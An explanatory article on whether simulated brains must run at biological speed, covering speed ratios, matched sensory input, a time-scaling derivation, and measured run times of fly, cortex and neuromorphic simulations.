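# Real-time constraints on brain simulation: must a simulated mind run at biological speed?

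## What it means for a simulated brain to run slow

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how activity in all or part of a brain changes over time. Researchers build these programs from wiring diagrams of nervous systems and measurements of single neurons, and use them to study perception, movement and disease. The programs rarely run at the speed of the tissue they model. The simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu and colleagues, 2024) took about five minutes to compute one second of activity in a fruit fly's brain. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) follows a model of one square millimetre of cortex that took several minutes to simulate one second of activity in 2014 and now runs about ten times faster than the tissue would.

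Philosophers and engineers have long argued over whether an accurate enough simulation of a brain could have experiences. If it could, a further question is whether it must run at biological speed to have the experience that the brain would have had. A simulation might take a minute, or a microsecond, to compute one second of brain activity.

The word "simulation" covers two kinds of program. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation in the narrow sense gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write like the diarist, but if a user asks about a childhood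 memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The argument about speed concerns emulations, although most of the literature calls them simulations.

### What the computer calculates

A neuron holds a voltage across its membrane. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and when it crosses a threshold the cell fires a spike, a brief pulse that travels to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The leaky integrate-and-fire model keeps this much of the biology and little else. Shiu and colleagues used it for all 127,400 neurons in their fly brain. Each neuron has a voltage *v* and a synaptic input *g*, which obey two equations and a rule:

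d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*rest)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

*g* goes up or down by a connection weight *w* whenever a connected neuron's spike arrives.

The neuron's voltage drifts back towards its resting value of −52 millivolts over a time *T* of 20 milliseconds. The input fades over a time *τ* of 5 milliseconds. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. The voltage then resets, and the neuron cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. A spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next cell.

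A digital computer handles such equations by cutting time into short steps of length d*t*. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues (2007), in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, describe the usual routine, which they call clock-driven. In outline, the program does this:

1. It takes the state of every neuron at time *t* and works out the state at *t* + d*t*.
2. It checks every neuron against the threshold.
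3. For each neuron over the threshold, it resets the voltage and enters the spike in a schedule, under the future step at which each target neuron should receive it.
4. It looks up the spikes due at the current step and adds their weights to the neurons that receive them.
5. It moves the time counter on by d*t* and starts again.

In these formulas, d*t* is the amount of simulated time in one step. It determines how far a voltage decays in a step and how many steps a spike waits before it arrives. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which Senk and colleagues give as the longest usable for their cortical model, the fly's 1.8-millisecond delay is 18 steps. The equations don't include the time the processor takes to compute a step, so the spike arrives 18 steps after it leaves whether each step takes a microsecond or a week to compute.

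What does set the computing time is the amount of work. Brette and colleagues put the cost of one second of biological time at roughly

*c*U × *N*/d*t* + *c*P × *F* × *N* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of neurons, *F* their average firing rate, *p* the number of synapses per neuron, and *c*U and *c*P the costs of updating one neuron and delivering one spike. Halving d*t* doubles the first term: the run gets slower and the simulated second stays a second. The firing rate is in the formula too, so a burst of activity takes longer to compute than a quiet stretch, and the speed of a run can wander while the model's own timing stays perfectly even.

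*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a builder's page about a 166,700-neuron fly model connected to a webcam and a small walking machine, gives two timings for simulating 20 milliseconds of fly time in 200 steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The simulation takes about 85 milliseconds on the computer's main processor, which is slower than real time, and about 14 milliseconds on the graphics card, which is faster.

### Two clocks and a stream of input

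Wall-clock time is what an ordinary clock beside the computer measures. Simulated time is the time that passes inside the model, such as the milliseconds between two simulated spikes. The speed ratio, *r*, is the number of simulated seconds the computer completes per wall-clock second. Biological speed is *r* = 1, and *r* = 0.1 is ten times slower. The simulated fly on the main processor runs at an *r* of about 0.23, and the model of Shiu and colleagues runs at about 1/300.

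Published speeds are easy to misread because papers use different conventions. Senk and colleagues report a "real-time factor", which is wall-clock time divided by model time, or 1/*r*, so a larger number means a slower simulation. In the title of Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, "sub-realtime" means faster than real time, because the run took less time than the activity it covered.

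A simulated brain also needs a sensory stream, the sequence of signals that replaces those from eyes, ears and body. The stream has its own speed, the input speed *s*, measured in seconds of the stream delivered per wall-clock second. A live microphone or camera has *s* = 1, but an operator can play a recording at any *s*.

In one wall-clock second, the simulated brain receives *s* seconds of the world's events while *r* seconds of simulated time pass. Each simulated second therefore contains *s*/*r* seconds of events, so by the brain's own clock the world appears to run at *s*/*r* times its normal pace. An event that lasts *D* seconds in the world takes *D* × *r*/*s* simulated seconds.

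Suppose a simulated listener runs at a tenth of biological speed (*r* = 0.1), and somebody speaks a ten-second sentence at four syllables per second. If the operator records the sentence and plays it to the listener at a tenth of its original speed, the input speed *s* equals *r*, and the input is matched. The sentence takes 100 wall-clock seconds to play, but only ten simulated seconds pass, so the syllables arrive at four per simulated second. The speech sounds normal to the listener, if it hears anything, and a short proof shows that nothing inside the model differs from a run at full speed. If the operator connects a live microphone instead, *s*/*r* is 10, and all forty syllables arrive in one simulated second.

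| Listener | *r* | *s* | Wall-clock seconds | Simulated seconds | Syllables per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological speed, live | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Slow, matched input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| Slow, live | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| Fast, matched input | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Fast, live | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.4 |

The same rule applies to brains that run fast. At *r* = 10, a live speaker seems slow, producing one syllable every two and a half simulated seconds.

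Because *r* can vary during a run, a recording played at a fixed slow rate may not stay matched to the simulation. It is safer for the program to fetch the next 0.1 milliseconds of sound each time it completes a 0.1-millisecond step. Then *s* follows *r* automatically, even through a pause.

So far the listener has only received input. In a closed loop, the brain's outputs also change what it senses next, as when it turns its head and the view shifts. Closing the loop is harder than many public demonstrations suggest. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the fly-brain videos that spread online that September and found that most of those with available source code had no full path from sensation to movement. Even a working loop doesn't prove that the simulated brain is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's neural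 wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly body walked highly realistically, although they call the combination biologically meaningless.

If the same program simulates the brain, the body and its surroundings, they all slow down together and the brain's input stays matched to its speed. A physical body still moves at normal speed, so the system works only if outputs arrive by certain wall-clock times, or deadlines. The walking machine in *Fly Rig Anatomy* has an explicit deadline, since its motors stop after 500 milliseconds without a command. The program sends one command per 20 milliseconds of fly time, so it would miss the deadline every time if *r* were below 0.04. At the speed of Shiu and colleagues' simulation, commands would come six seconds apart.

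### Experience and computation

The experience at issue is phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is "something it is like" to be that system, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. The taste of chocolate and the sting of a scraped knee are standard examples. Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for this kind of consciousness, whether neurons, silicon or something else runs it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the objections to conscious computers without taking a side, notes that speed is awkward for this view because the standard theory of computation counts steps and leaves out how long each one takes. A functionalist who accepts that theory as it stands has no obvious reason to think a slow mind differs from a quick one, but does have to decide what happens to an experience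 if someone pauses the machine halfway through it for a thousand years. People who reject functionalism may hold that physical timing matters in itself, or that no digital computer is conscious at any speed. These arguments don't show that the present fly models are conscious, and Mineault says flatly that they are not. The models are useful here because their timing is on record.

### Three questions in one

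The question of whether a simulated brain must run in real time can mean at least three things. The first is whether a slowed or accelerated system has the same experience as the brain at its normal speed, or any experience at all. The second is whether the system can respond to events in time, for example to catch a ball or answer someone before they walk away. The third is how long the experience lasts.

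One argument shows how easily simulated time gets confused with real time. In *and everyone gets a robot pony*, the biologist PZ Myers (2012) attacked the idea that a scanned and simulated brain could run faster than the original. He objected that some brain cells respond to small differences in when their inputs arrive, so turning up the speed would wreck the interactions between the parts. A commenter, Andrew G., answered that the simulation includes those interactions, and that holding a program to real time is harder than letting it run at whatever speed the hardware allows.

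The commenter is right about the brain's inner workings. Two simulated spikes three milliseconds apart are thirty steps apart at every value of *r*, and a cell that responds to the gap will respond in the same way. Myers then changed his objection to one about the senses, writing that without a sped-up model of the surroundings as well, the fast brain would be in a sensory deprivation tank. He has a point. Two clicks that reach a live microphone three milliseconds apart reach the listener at *r* = 0.1 only 0.3 simulated milliseconds apart, and a cell tuned to that gap will respond differently. Andrew G. proposed simulating a body and an environment too, in no more detail than the brain needs, which amounts to matched input. Another commenter, Marcus Ranum, remembered moving an operating system to faster hardware and finding that it went wrong wherever it relied on a disk being ready after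 a certain number of ticks. This was also a mismatch between a part that had changed speed and one that had not.

The exchange addressed only whether the simulation would compute the same thing. Deciding whether the same computation at a different speed produces the same experience requires a further premise, such as functionalism, and nobody in the exchange supplied one.

The three answers can differ widely, as the listener with matched input shows. A functionalist will say that it hears the sentence just as a person would. But it is useless as a conversation partner, because it reaches the last syllable ninety seconds after the speaker has stopped. Engineers who call real-time speed important are usually thinking of this problem. Kurth and colleagues mention robotics and closed-loop applications, and they want simulations to run faster than real time for the study of learning, which takes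 hours or days.

The listener's experience of hearing the sentence has an objective duration and a felt duration. Objective duration is how long an experience lasts by a clock that travels with the subject or its hardware. For this listener it is 100 seconds, assuming the experience lasts as long as the computation. Felt duration is how long the experience seems to the subject to last as it happens. If the listener's sense of time depends on its simulated neurons, the sentence seems to take ten seconds.

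Anyone judging a particular case does best to start with what can be established from the records. The first thing to check is the speed, *r*, making sure the ratio isn't inverted. The second is the timing of the input, which has to come before any theory of consciousness. If *s* and *r* differ, the brain is computing something else, so its experience could differ even on a functionalist view, and it would be a mistake to blame the slowness itself. The third is what the simulation is connected to, and whether any of those connections has a deadline. For the fly simulation on the main processor, *r* is 0.23, a live webcam makes the room go by at a little over four times its normal pace, and the motors cut out after half a second.

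The choice of theory comes only after that. The verdict may rest on functionalism, on a view that gives physical time a role, or on one that rules out digital minds altogether. The question of duration comes last, because it needs an answer only if there is an experience to time.

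## How fast brain simulations run today

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) reports run times for a close copy of the fruit-fly model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The simulation took 4.4 seconds in Brian 2, a standard simulator for ordinary computers, and 0.054 seconds on twelve Loihi 2 chips, which Intel designed for networks of spiking neurons. The speed ratio *r* for nearly the same equations has therefore risen from 1/300 in the 2024 paper to about 19 on the Loihi 2 chips. Because a published speed describes one run on one machine, it can't be applied to the model in general.

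### Working out *r* from a paper

When a paper gives both the simulated and the wall-clock time, *r* can be calculated by dividing one by the other, counting only the time when the model is active. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) spent 55.5 seconds building a model of monkey cortex before its first spike. Including that time would make a short run look far slower than it was.

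Some papers report only the core-hours used, where a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review, describes a large network that took about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to produce ten seconds of activity. If all the cores worked throughout, the run lasted 200/768 of an hour, or about 940 seconds. That is 94 wall-clock seconds per simulated second, so *r* is about 0.011. We can't calculate *r* this way when a paper gives only a total for a whole project, as Muñoz Arias (2026) does in *The cyborg fly*, reporting about 1,700 core-hours for all his simulations together.

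Intervals in milliseconds can also be mistaken for running speeds. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain and a simulated body that exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) uses an interval of 50 milliseconds. Both intervals are in simulated time, so neither shows how fast the simulation runs.

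The phrase "real-time factor" causes the most confusion because it has two opposite meanings. Senk and colleagues use it for 1/*r*, as is common in computational neuroscience. Kurth and colleagues and *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023) do the same. Robotics software such as the Gazebo simulator uses it for *r* itself. Golosio and colleagues' monkey model has a real-time factor of 15 in the neuroscience sense, so *r* = 1/15, or 0.067. A robot simulator that displays a real-time factor of 0.5 is running at *r* = 0.5, which a neuroscientist would write as a factor of 2. Papers that join a simulated brain to a simulated body draw on both fields, so it helps to check whether the text says "faster" or "slower" before inverting a reported factor.

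Even a correct *r* is usually an average. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) separates mean real time, in which a whole run takes no longer than the activity it covers, from true real time, in which the machine processes every spike within the time step that produced it. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) simulated a fly's brain and nerve cord on one FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire, and showed it images of handwritten digits. The simulation computed each 100 milliseconds of activity in 87 milliseconds on average and never took more than 93. Yet in a detailed trace of one image, about 8% of the 0.1-millisecond steps overran, which could delay commands if the simulation were controlling a motor. Sustained all-white images raised the average to 108 milliseconds, for an *r* of 0.92.

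### What sets the speed

Brette and colleagues' formula for the computation a simulation requires has one term for updating neurons and another for delivering spikes. The fly experiments on Loihi 2 show the second term coming to dominate as firing increases. When Wang and colleagues simulated the fly tasting a little sugar, only about 0.3% of the model's neurons fired, and *r* was 19. They then made every neuron fire at a set background rate. At 0.5 spikes per second *r* was 5.3, at 5 spikes per second it was just over 1, and at 40 spikes per second it was 0.17. The same increase from 0.5 to 40 spikes per second slowed Brian 2 by only about 40%, because Brian 2 was already spending most of its time on idle neurons.

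The number of synapses affects speed because the simulator must deliver each spike to every neuron it reaches. One neuron in Ye's fly model has 11,200 outgoing connections. Synapses also take up memory, and fetching data from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. Ye calculated that keeping the state of every neuron in the FPGA board's external memory would require about 17 gigabytes of traffic per second, nearly seven times what the memory connection could carry. He had to reduce each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24 so that all the states would fit on the chip.

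A longer time step saves work, but the gain is smaller when neurons spike often. When Wang and colleagues lengthened theirs from 0.1 to 1 millisecond, the chips ran 4.3 times faster in the sugar experiment, where few neurons spiked. At 40 spikes per second they ran only 1.2 times faster, because the number of spikes to deliver hadn't changed. The longer step also altered the model, since a spike's 1.8-millisecond delay and a neuron's 2.2-millisecond rest after firing both had to be rounded to 2 milliseconds.

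Communication between processors limits how much extra hardware can help. Each processor can compute ahead only by the shortest delay in the network before it needs the latest spikes from the others. In the cortical model that Kurth and colleagues used, that delay is 0.1 milliseconds. The processors must therefore exchange spikes 10,000 times per simulated second, and at *r* = 1 each round of computing and exchanging must take no more than 100 microseconds. Doubling the number of processors halves each one's share of the computing but doesn't shorten the exchange. Golosio and colleagues call this communication the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. The benchmarks in *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021) point to the same problem in the cortical and monkey models. Kurth and colleagues beat earlier records partly because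 they ran the simulation on a single machine with 128 cores, where messages travel a shorter distance.

The amount of computation a simulation needs depends partly on its neuron model. An integrate-and-fire neuron is a point with one voltage. A multi-compartment neuron is a branching tree in which each piece has its own voltage and passes current to its neighbours, so one cell needs many coupled equations. The simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of Japan's largest supercomputers, uses multi-compartment neurons. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, which helped to build the simulation, reports that it has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a blog post about the project, reports that one simulated second took about 32 wall-clock seconds. Golosio and colleagues' monkey model has nearly as many synapses, 24.2 billion,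 but it uses point neurons and ran twice as fast as the mouse simulation on 32 graphics cards. The machines differ too much for a clean comparison, but the gap in hardware gives some idea of how much more computation detailed neurons need.

Recording the results also takes time. Golosio and colleagues cut computing time by about 20% in another network by switching off spike recording, and Wang and colleagues left out their spike counters when they timed the chips.

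### Chips that can wait and chips that can't

Neuromorphic hardware copies part of the brain's organisation, usually by placing memory beside many small processors. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker, which is built from many simple ARM processors, are digital. They store a neuron's voltage as a number in memory, which stays the same until a processor computes the next step. An operator can slow the simulation by any amount by pausing between steps. If the program waits for each step to finish, a digital chip also slows when it has more work, as in the thirtyfold drop in speed on Loihi 2.

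An analog chip has no steps. In BrainScaleS, a system developed at Heidelberg University, each neuron is a small electrical circuit, and a real voltage on a capacitor stands for the voltage across the cell's membrane. The voltage leaks away with a time constant

*τ* = *C*/*g*,

where *C* is the capacitance and *g* the conductance of the leak. If the cell's time constant is 20 milliseconds and the circuit's is 20 microseconds, the circuit completes the same decay a thousand times sooner, so *r* = 1,000. This is roughly the speed for which engineers designed the current generation, BrainScaleS-2. They can tune the conductances within limits, but they can't tell the circuit to wait, because the charge goes on leaking while they do.

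An analog chip therefore runs at the same speed even under a heavy load. If the digital links that carry its spikes become too busy, spikes arrive late or get lost, so an overload causes errors, whereas a digital machine could take longer instead. The fixed speed also constrains the input. At *r* = 1,000, one second of speech from a live microphone would last more than sixteen simulated minutes.

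### The measured speeds

The Potjans-Diesmann microcircuit is the closest thing the field has to a standard test. It models a square millimetre of cortex, with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and Senk and colleagues followed progress in simulating it. Kurth and colleagues collected results for the model up to 2021, and Ye adds neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGAs that runs it at twenty times biological speed.

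| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 processors | 0.0004 |
| Microcircuit, 2018 | 80,000 | 300 million | Conventional processors, NEST software | 0.40 |
| Microcircuit, 2018 | 80,000 | 300 million | Graphics card | 0.54 |
| Microcircuit, 2019 | 80,000 | 300 million | SpiNNaker | 1.0 |
| Microcircuit, 2021 | 80,000 | 300 million | Graphics card | 1.4 |
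| Microcircuit, 2021 | 80,000 | 300 million | One 128-core computer, NEST software | 1.5 |
| Microcircuit, 2023 | 80,000 | 300 million | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 20 |
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 512 | 131,000 | Analog circuits | 1,000 (by design) |
| Monkey visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 graphics cards | 0.067 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | 0.031 |
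| Fly brain, 2025 | 140,000 | 50 million | Ordinary computer, Brian 2 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Fly brain, 2025 | 140,000 | 50 million | 12 Loihi 2 chips, 0.1 ms steps | 0.17 to 19 |
| Fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 124 million | One FPGA | 1.15 |

Simulation programs usually merge all the synapses from one neuron to another into a single weighted connection. For the fly, this leaves about 15 million connections in the brain model and 25.6 million in Ye's model.

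Ye's chip has no body attached. *Fly Rig Anatomy* gives the clearest timing for a fly model that does have one. Moving the simulation of its walking machine from the main processor to the graphics card raises *r* from 0.23 to about 1.4. Eon Systems' account of its virtual fly gives no speed.

### What the fast models leave out

The K computer run is the largest in the table and the least like a brain. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) explains that the team connected the neurons at random because the run was meant to test the software and the machine. Simulating one second took 40 minutes, and the network was about 1% the size of a human brain's.

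The microcircuit has a realistic number of synapses per neuron, about 10,000, but its wiring is also random within rules for each cell type, and the model doesn't include each cell's position in the tissue. Its synapses didn't change with experience in these tests. The monkey model joins 32 visual areas and represents each by a one-square-millimetre patch. The mouse simulation has much more detailed cells and covers the whole cortex, but not the rest of the brain.

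The human-scale figures describe network size, not speed. Golosio and colleagues ran a random network of 230 million neurons on 1,024 graphics cards, and project that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. To estimate the memory needed for networks beyond their largest run, they had four processes each build their share of a larger network without building the rest. No spikes travelled through it, so the test gave no simulation speed. They also mention the Digital Brain project, which has simulated up to ten billion neurons on thousands of graphics cards, but without storing individual synapses.

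The fly models look better because they use the fly's mapped wiring, but a wiring diagram gives only the number of synapses between two cells, so modellers have to guess how strong those synapses are. It also misses most gap junctions, the electrical contacts through which some neurons drive each other directly. In Minnick and colleagues' model, the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, couldn't activate the jump muscle's motor neuron until they added a gap junction by hand. The models also lack most of the chemical signals that change a fly's behaviour when it is hungry or aroused. Eon Systems lists hormones, learning and internal state among the things its simulated fly largely lacks.

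These gaps affect behaviour. Muñoz Arias connected two complete fly nervous systems to simulated bodies and got several reflexes, including one that stiffens a leg when something pushes it. Neither simulated fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without an engineered controller. Minnick and colleagues reported that their fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. When Muñoz Arias rebuilt their setup, he found that a hand-written steering rule did the navigating and that the network supplied it with a single number. His rebuild scored only 71%, but when he held that number constant, a fly with scrambled wiring did as well as the intact one.

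Shortcuts taken for speed add errors. When Ye's model used compressed states, its average firing rates stayed within a quarter of a spike per second of the uncompressed version's, but only 42% of its spikes matched exactly. This was accurate enough for recognising digits, the task Ye tested. Whether it is accurate enough for an emulation depends on whether the chosen level of detail includes the timing of single spikes.

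The missing biology also makes these speeds unreliable as forecasts. In Minnick and colleagues' unmodified network, any odour activates 68% of the Kenyon cells, a group of neurons involved in learning smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. In the sugar experiment on Loihi 2, almost the entire brain was silent because the model has no background activity. More firing means more computation, so a faithful fly emulation could run slower or faster than either model on the same chips, even without simulating the chemistry.

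## Slowing the brain and its input together

If a simulation's input is slowed or sped up by the same factor as the simulation, the simulated brain goes through the same states in the same order, whether a second of its activity takes a microsecond or a month to compute. The proof uses one rule from calculus and applies to any model in which the present state and input determine what happens next.

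### The derivation

Let *x*(*t*) stand for the complete state of the brain at time *t*, meaning every voltage, synaptic strength and chemical level that the model includes. Let *u*(*t*) be the sensory stream. The model is then

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*),

where *f* is the rule that turns the current state and input into a rate of change. The fly neuron's drift towards −52 millivolts is one small part of such a rule.

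Now run the same model at speed ratio *r* and describe it by the wall clock, writing *w* for wall-clock time. After *w* wall-clock seconds, *rw* simulated seconds have passed. With matched input, the brain at that moment receives *v*(*w*) = *u*(*rw*). Call the state of this run *y*(*w*). Everything in it changes at *r* times the usual rate, so

d*y*/d*w* = *r* *f*(*y*, *v*).

The claim is that *y*(*w*) = *x*(*rw*). By the chain rule, differentiating *x*(*rw*) with respect to *w* gives *r* *f*(*x*(*rw*), *u*(*rw*)), which equals *r* *f*(*x*(*rw*), *v*(*w*)). So the original history, stretched by 1/*r*, obeys the slowed equation, and it begins in the same state as the slowed run. For any reasonably smooth *f*, an equation and a starting state allow only one solution, so the stretched history and the slowed run are identical.

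At *r* = 0.1, the state after 50 wall-clock seconds is the one the original brain had after five. Spikes occur at corresponding moments in both runs, because a neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and the voltage follows the same course in both. Spikes also have the same causes, so if a spike in one cell pushed another over its threshold in the original, the same spike does so in the slowed run.

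Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, give the same derivation for recurrent neural networks, artificial networks whose units feed back into one another. When the input runs at α times its old speed, multiplying the whole right-hand side of the network's equation by α changes the speed of its activity by the same factor, with all the connection weights unchanged. They also show that, in the simplest case, a trace of past activity fades as e^(−α*t*) once the input stops, so at a tenth of the speed it lasts ten times as long by the wall clock and as long as before in simulated time. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the derivation and adds that the activity nearly freezes as α approaches zero.

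Both papers describe ordinary recurrent networks as "not invariant" to a change of time scale, meaning that a network whose own rates stay fixed will respond differently to a stretched input. This does not contradict the case here, because the network's rates change along with the input.

The speed doesn't have to be constant. Tallec and Ollivier replace α*t* with any smoothly increasing function of time, and α with that function's slope. For a simulation, the function is the number of simulated seconds completed so far, and its slope is the current value of *r*. This covers a run that slows down whenever the neurons fire a lot. A pause is the limiting case where *r* = 0, and nothing changes until the operator restarts the program, provided the input also stops.

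The proof requires that the rule *f* not refer to the wall clock, a condition a careless programmer could break. Suppose the program made the simulated brain sleepy after sixteen hours by the computer's clock. At *r* = 0.1, the brain would get sleepy after 1.6 simulated hours awake, and the two histories would diverge.

### Two inputs, five milliseconds apart

A single neuron can illustrate the cancellation. Suppose its voltage starts at zero and decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Each input raises the voltage by one unit, the neuron fires at 1.9, and two inputs arrive 5 milliseconds apart. When the second input arrives, the first has decayed to e^(−5/20), or about 0.78. The voltage therefore peaks at about 1.78, and the neuron does not fire.

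At *r* = 0.1, the time constant lasts 200 wall-clock milliseconds and the gap between the inputs lasts 50. The first input fades to e^(−50/200) of its initial size, the same fraction as at biological speed. This fraction depends only on the ratio of the gap to the time constant, and *r* cancels in that ratio.

| *r* | Time constant by the wall clock | Gap by the wall clock | Peak voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
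| 1/300 | 6 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | 200 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 1.78 |
| 1 | 20 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2 milliseconds | 0.5 milliseconds | 1.78 |
| 10,000 | 2 microseconds | 0.5 microseconds | 1.78 |

This neuron would fire only if its inputs arrived within about 2.1 simulated milliseconds of each other. With matched input, changing *r* does not bring them closer together in simulated time.

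Real neurons may do a rough version of this. People understand speech at anything from about half to double the usual rate, and to explain this, Gütig and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Time-Warp–Invariant Neuronal Processing*, proposed that incoming spikes open channels in a cell's membrane, which lets charge leak away faster and shortens the cell's time constant. Faster speech brings more spikes per second, so the cell speeds up with its input. When they compressed a pattern of 500 spikes from half a second to a quarter of a second, their model neuron's voltage followed nearly the same curve in half the time. The match is only approximate because some of the cell's rates, such as its resting leak, don't change with the speech, whereas in a slowed simulation *r* multiplies every rate and the match is exact.

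### Delays, time steps and noise

A spike takes time to travel, so how fast a neuron's state changes can depend on what another neuron was doing a moment earlier. If the delay is *D*, the rule for that change includes the earlier state *x*(*t* − *D*). In the slowed run, the corresponding state is *y*(*w* − *D*/*r*), so the delay must last *D*/*r* by the wall clock. A 2-millisecond delay becomes 20 milliseconds at *r* = 0.1.

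Digital programs, which store a delay as a number of steps, get this right automatically, but analog chips may not. On the first BrainScaleS system, the predecessor of the chip designed for *r* = 1,000, neurons run about 10,000 times faster than biology, according to *Accelerated physical emulation of Bayesian inference in spiking neural networks* (2018). Operators can adjust the speed by setting the neurons' parameters, as *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) notes. They can't set the travel times of the spikes, and *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues, 2014) lists this among the three main ways the hardware distorts a model.

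Suppose a spike takes 0.2 microseconds to cross such a chip. At *r* = 10,000, that represents a delay of 2 milliseconds in the model. If the operator doubles the neurons' time constants to bring *r* down to 5,000, the spike still takes 0.2 microseconds, which now represents 1 millisecond. The chip is then running a different model, with delays half as long relative to the neurons' time constants.

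For a digital machine, the argument is even simpler than the calculus. The program computes each state from the one before by a fixed rule, *x*ₖ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), where *k* counts steps. If two runs agree at step *k* and receive the same input there, they agree at step *k* + 1, and so on to the end. The time the processor spends on or between steps doesn't appear in *F*. Time steps introduce errors, but the error depends on the length of the step in simulated time, so it is the same at every *r*. For example, if a simple program with 0.1-millisecond steps multiplies the neuron's voltage by 0.995 at each step, the peak comes out at 1.7783, where the exact equation gives 1.7788.

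Running the program on a slower processor leaves its states identical, but slowing it by making smaller changes per step in effect uses a finer time step and gives slightly different results. The difference can be large when the steps are coarse, as in Tallec and Ollivier's discrete network. At α = 1, a single step removes all of a unit's old activity. At α = 0.1, ten steps cover the same stretch of model time and leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of that activity. The continuous equation leaves 37%.

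Moving a model to another machine can also change the results slightly, because processors round numbers and may add the same spikes in a different order. In a sensitive network, these small differences can grow. They can occur even between two machines running at the same speed, so it would be wrong to attribute them to *r*.

Programs usually simulate random noise with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting number called the seed. If runs at different speeds use the same seed and assign the numbers to steps in the same order, each step gets the same number and the runs stay identical. In *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, Salom (2020) finds it hard to see why good enough pseudo-random numbers wouldn't reproduce the behaviour of a brain that works partly by chance.

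In an analog circuit the noise is physical and nobody can replay it, so the most an operator can do is match its statistics. Random nudges partly cancel, and their total effect grows with the square root of time. If the original equation has noise of strength *σ*,

d*x* = *f*(*x*, *u*) d*t* + *σ* d*B*,

where *B* is a random walk, the slowed one has to be

d*y* = *r* *f*(*y*, *v*) d*w* + √*r* *σ* d*B*.

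The ordinary terms scale by *r* and the noise by √*r*. If an engineer slowed a circuit to *r* = 0.1 without scaling its noise, the noise would have ten times as long to build up in each simulated second and would be √10, or about 3.2, times too strong. At *r* = 1,000, it would be about 32 times too weak. With the right scaling, the slowed circuit has the same possible histories as the original, with the same probabilities, though it will almost certainly follow a different one.

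### Myers's objections to a faster brain

The derivation settles most of the argument between PZ Myers and his commenters. The processes that Myers thought a faster run would disrupt are all part of *f*, so they speed up together. They include timing-sensitive cells, fatigue, and synapses that change according to the timing of spikes. Myers had good reasons to doubt that anyone could scan a brain finely enough to model fatigue correctly, but a model that left it out or got it wrong would also be wrong at biological speed.

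Marcus Ranum, the commenter with the operating-system story, also gave the example of a simulated V-8 engine. He argued that if the simulation is accurate, speeding it up to 10,000 revolutions per minute will blow up the engine, because the simulated oil can't keep the bearings lubricated. This confuses two ways of going faster. Opening the simulated throttle makes the engine turn more often per simulated minute, and an accurate model should fail. Raising *r* speeds up the whole simulation, including the oil. At *r* = 10, an engine idling at 1,000 revolutions per simulated minute turns 10,000 times per wall-clock minute, but the oil still has the same simulated time to reach the bearings on each turn, so the engine keeps idling.

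A simulated environment can keep the fast brain out of Myers's sensory deprivation tank without being a sped-up model of the whole universe. In the equation, the surroundings affect the brain only through *u*, so the simulated environment only has to supply the right signals.

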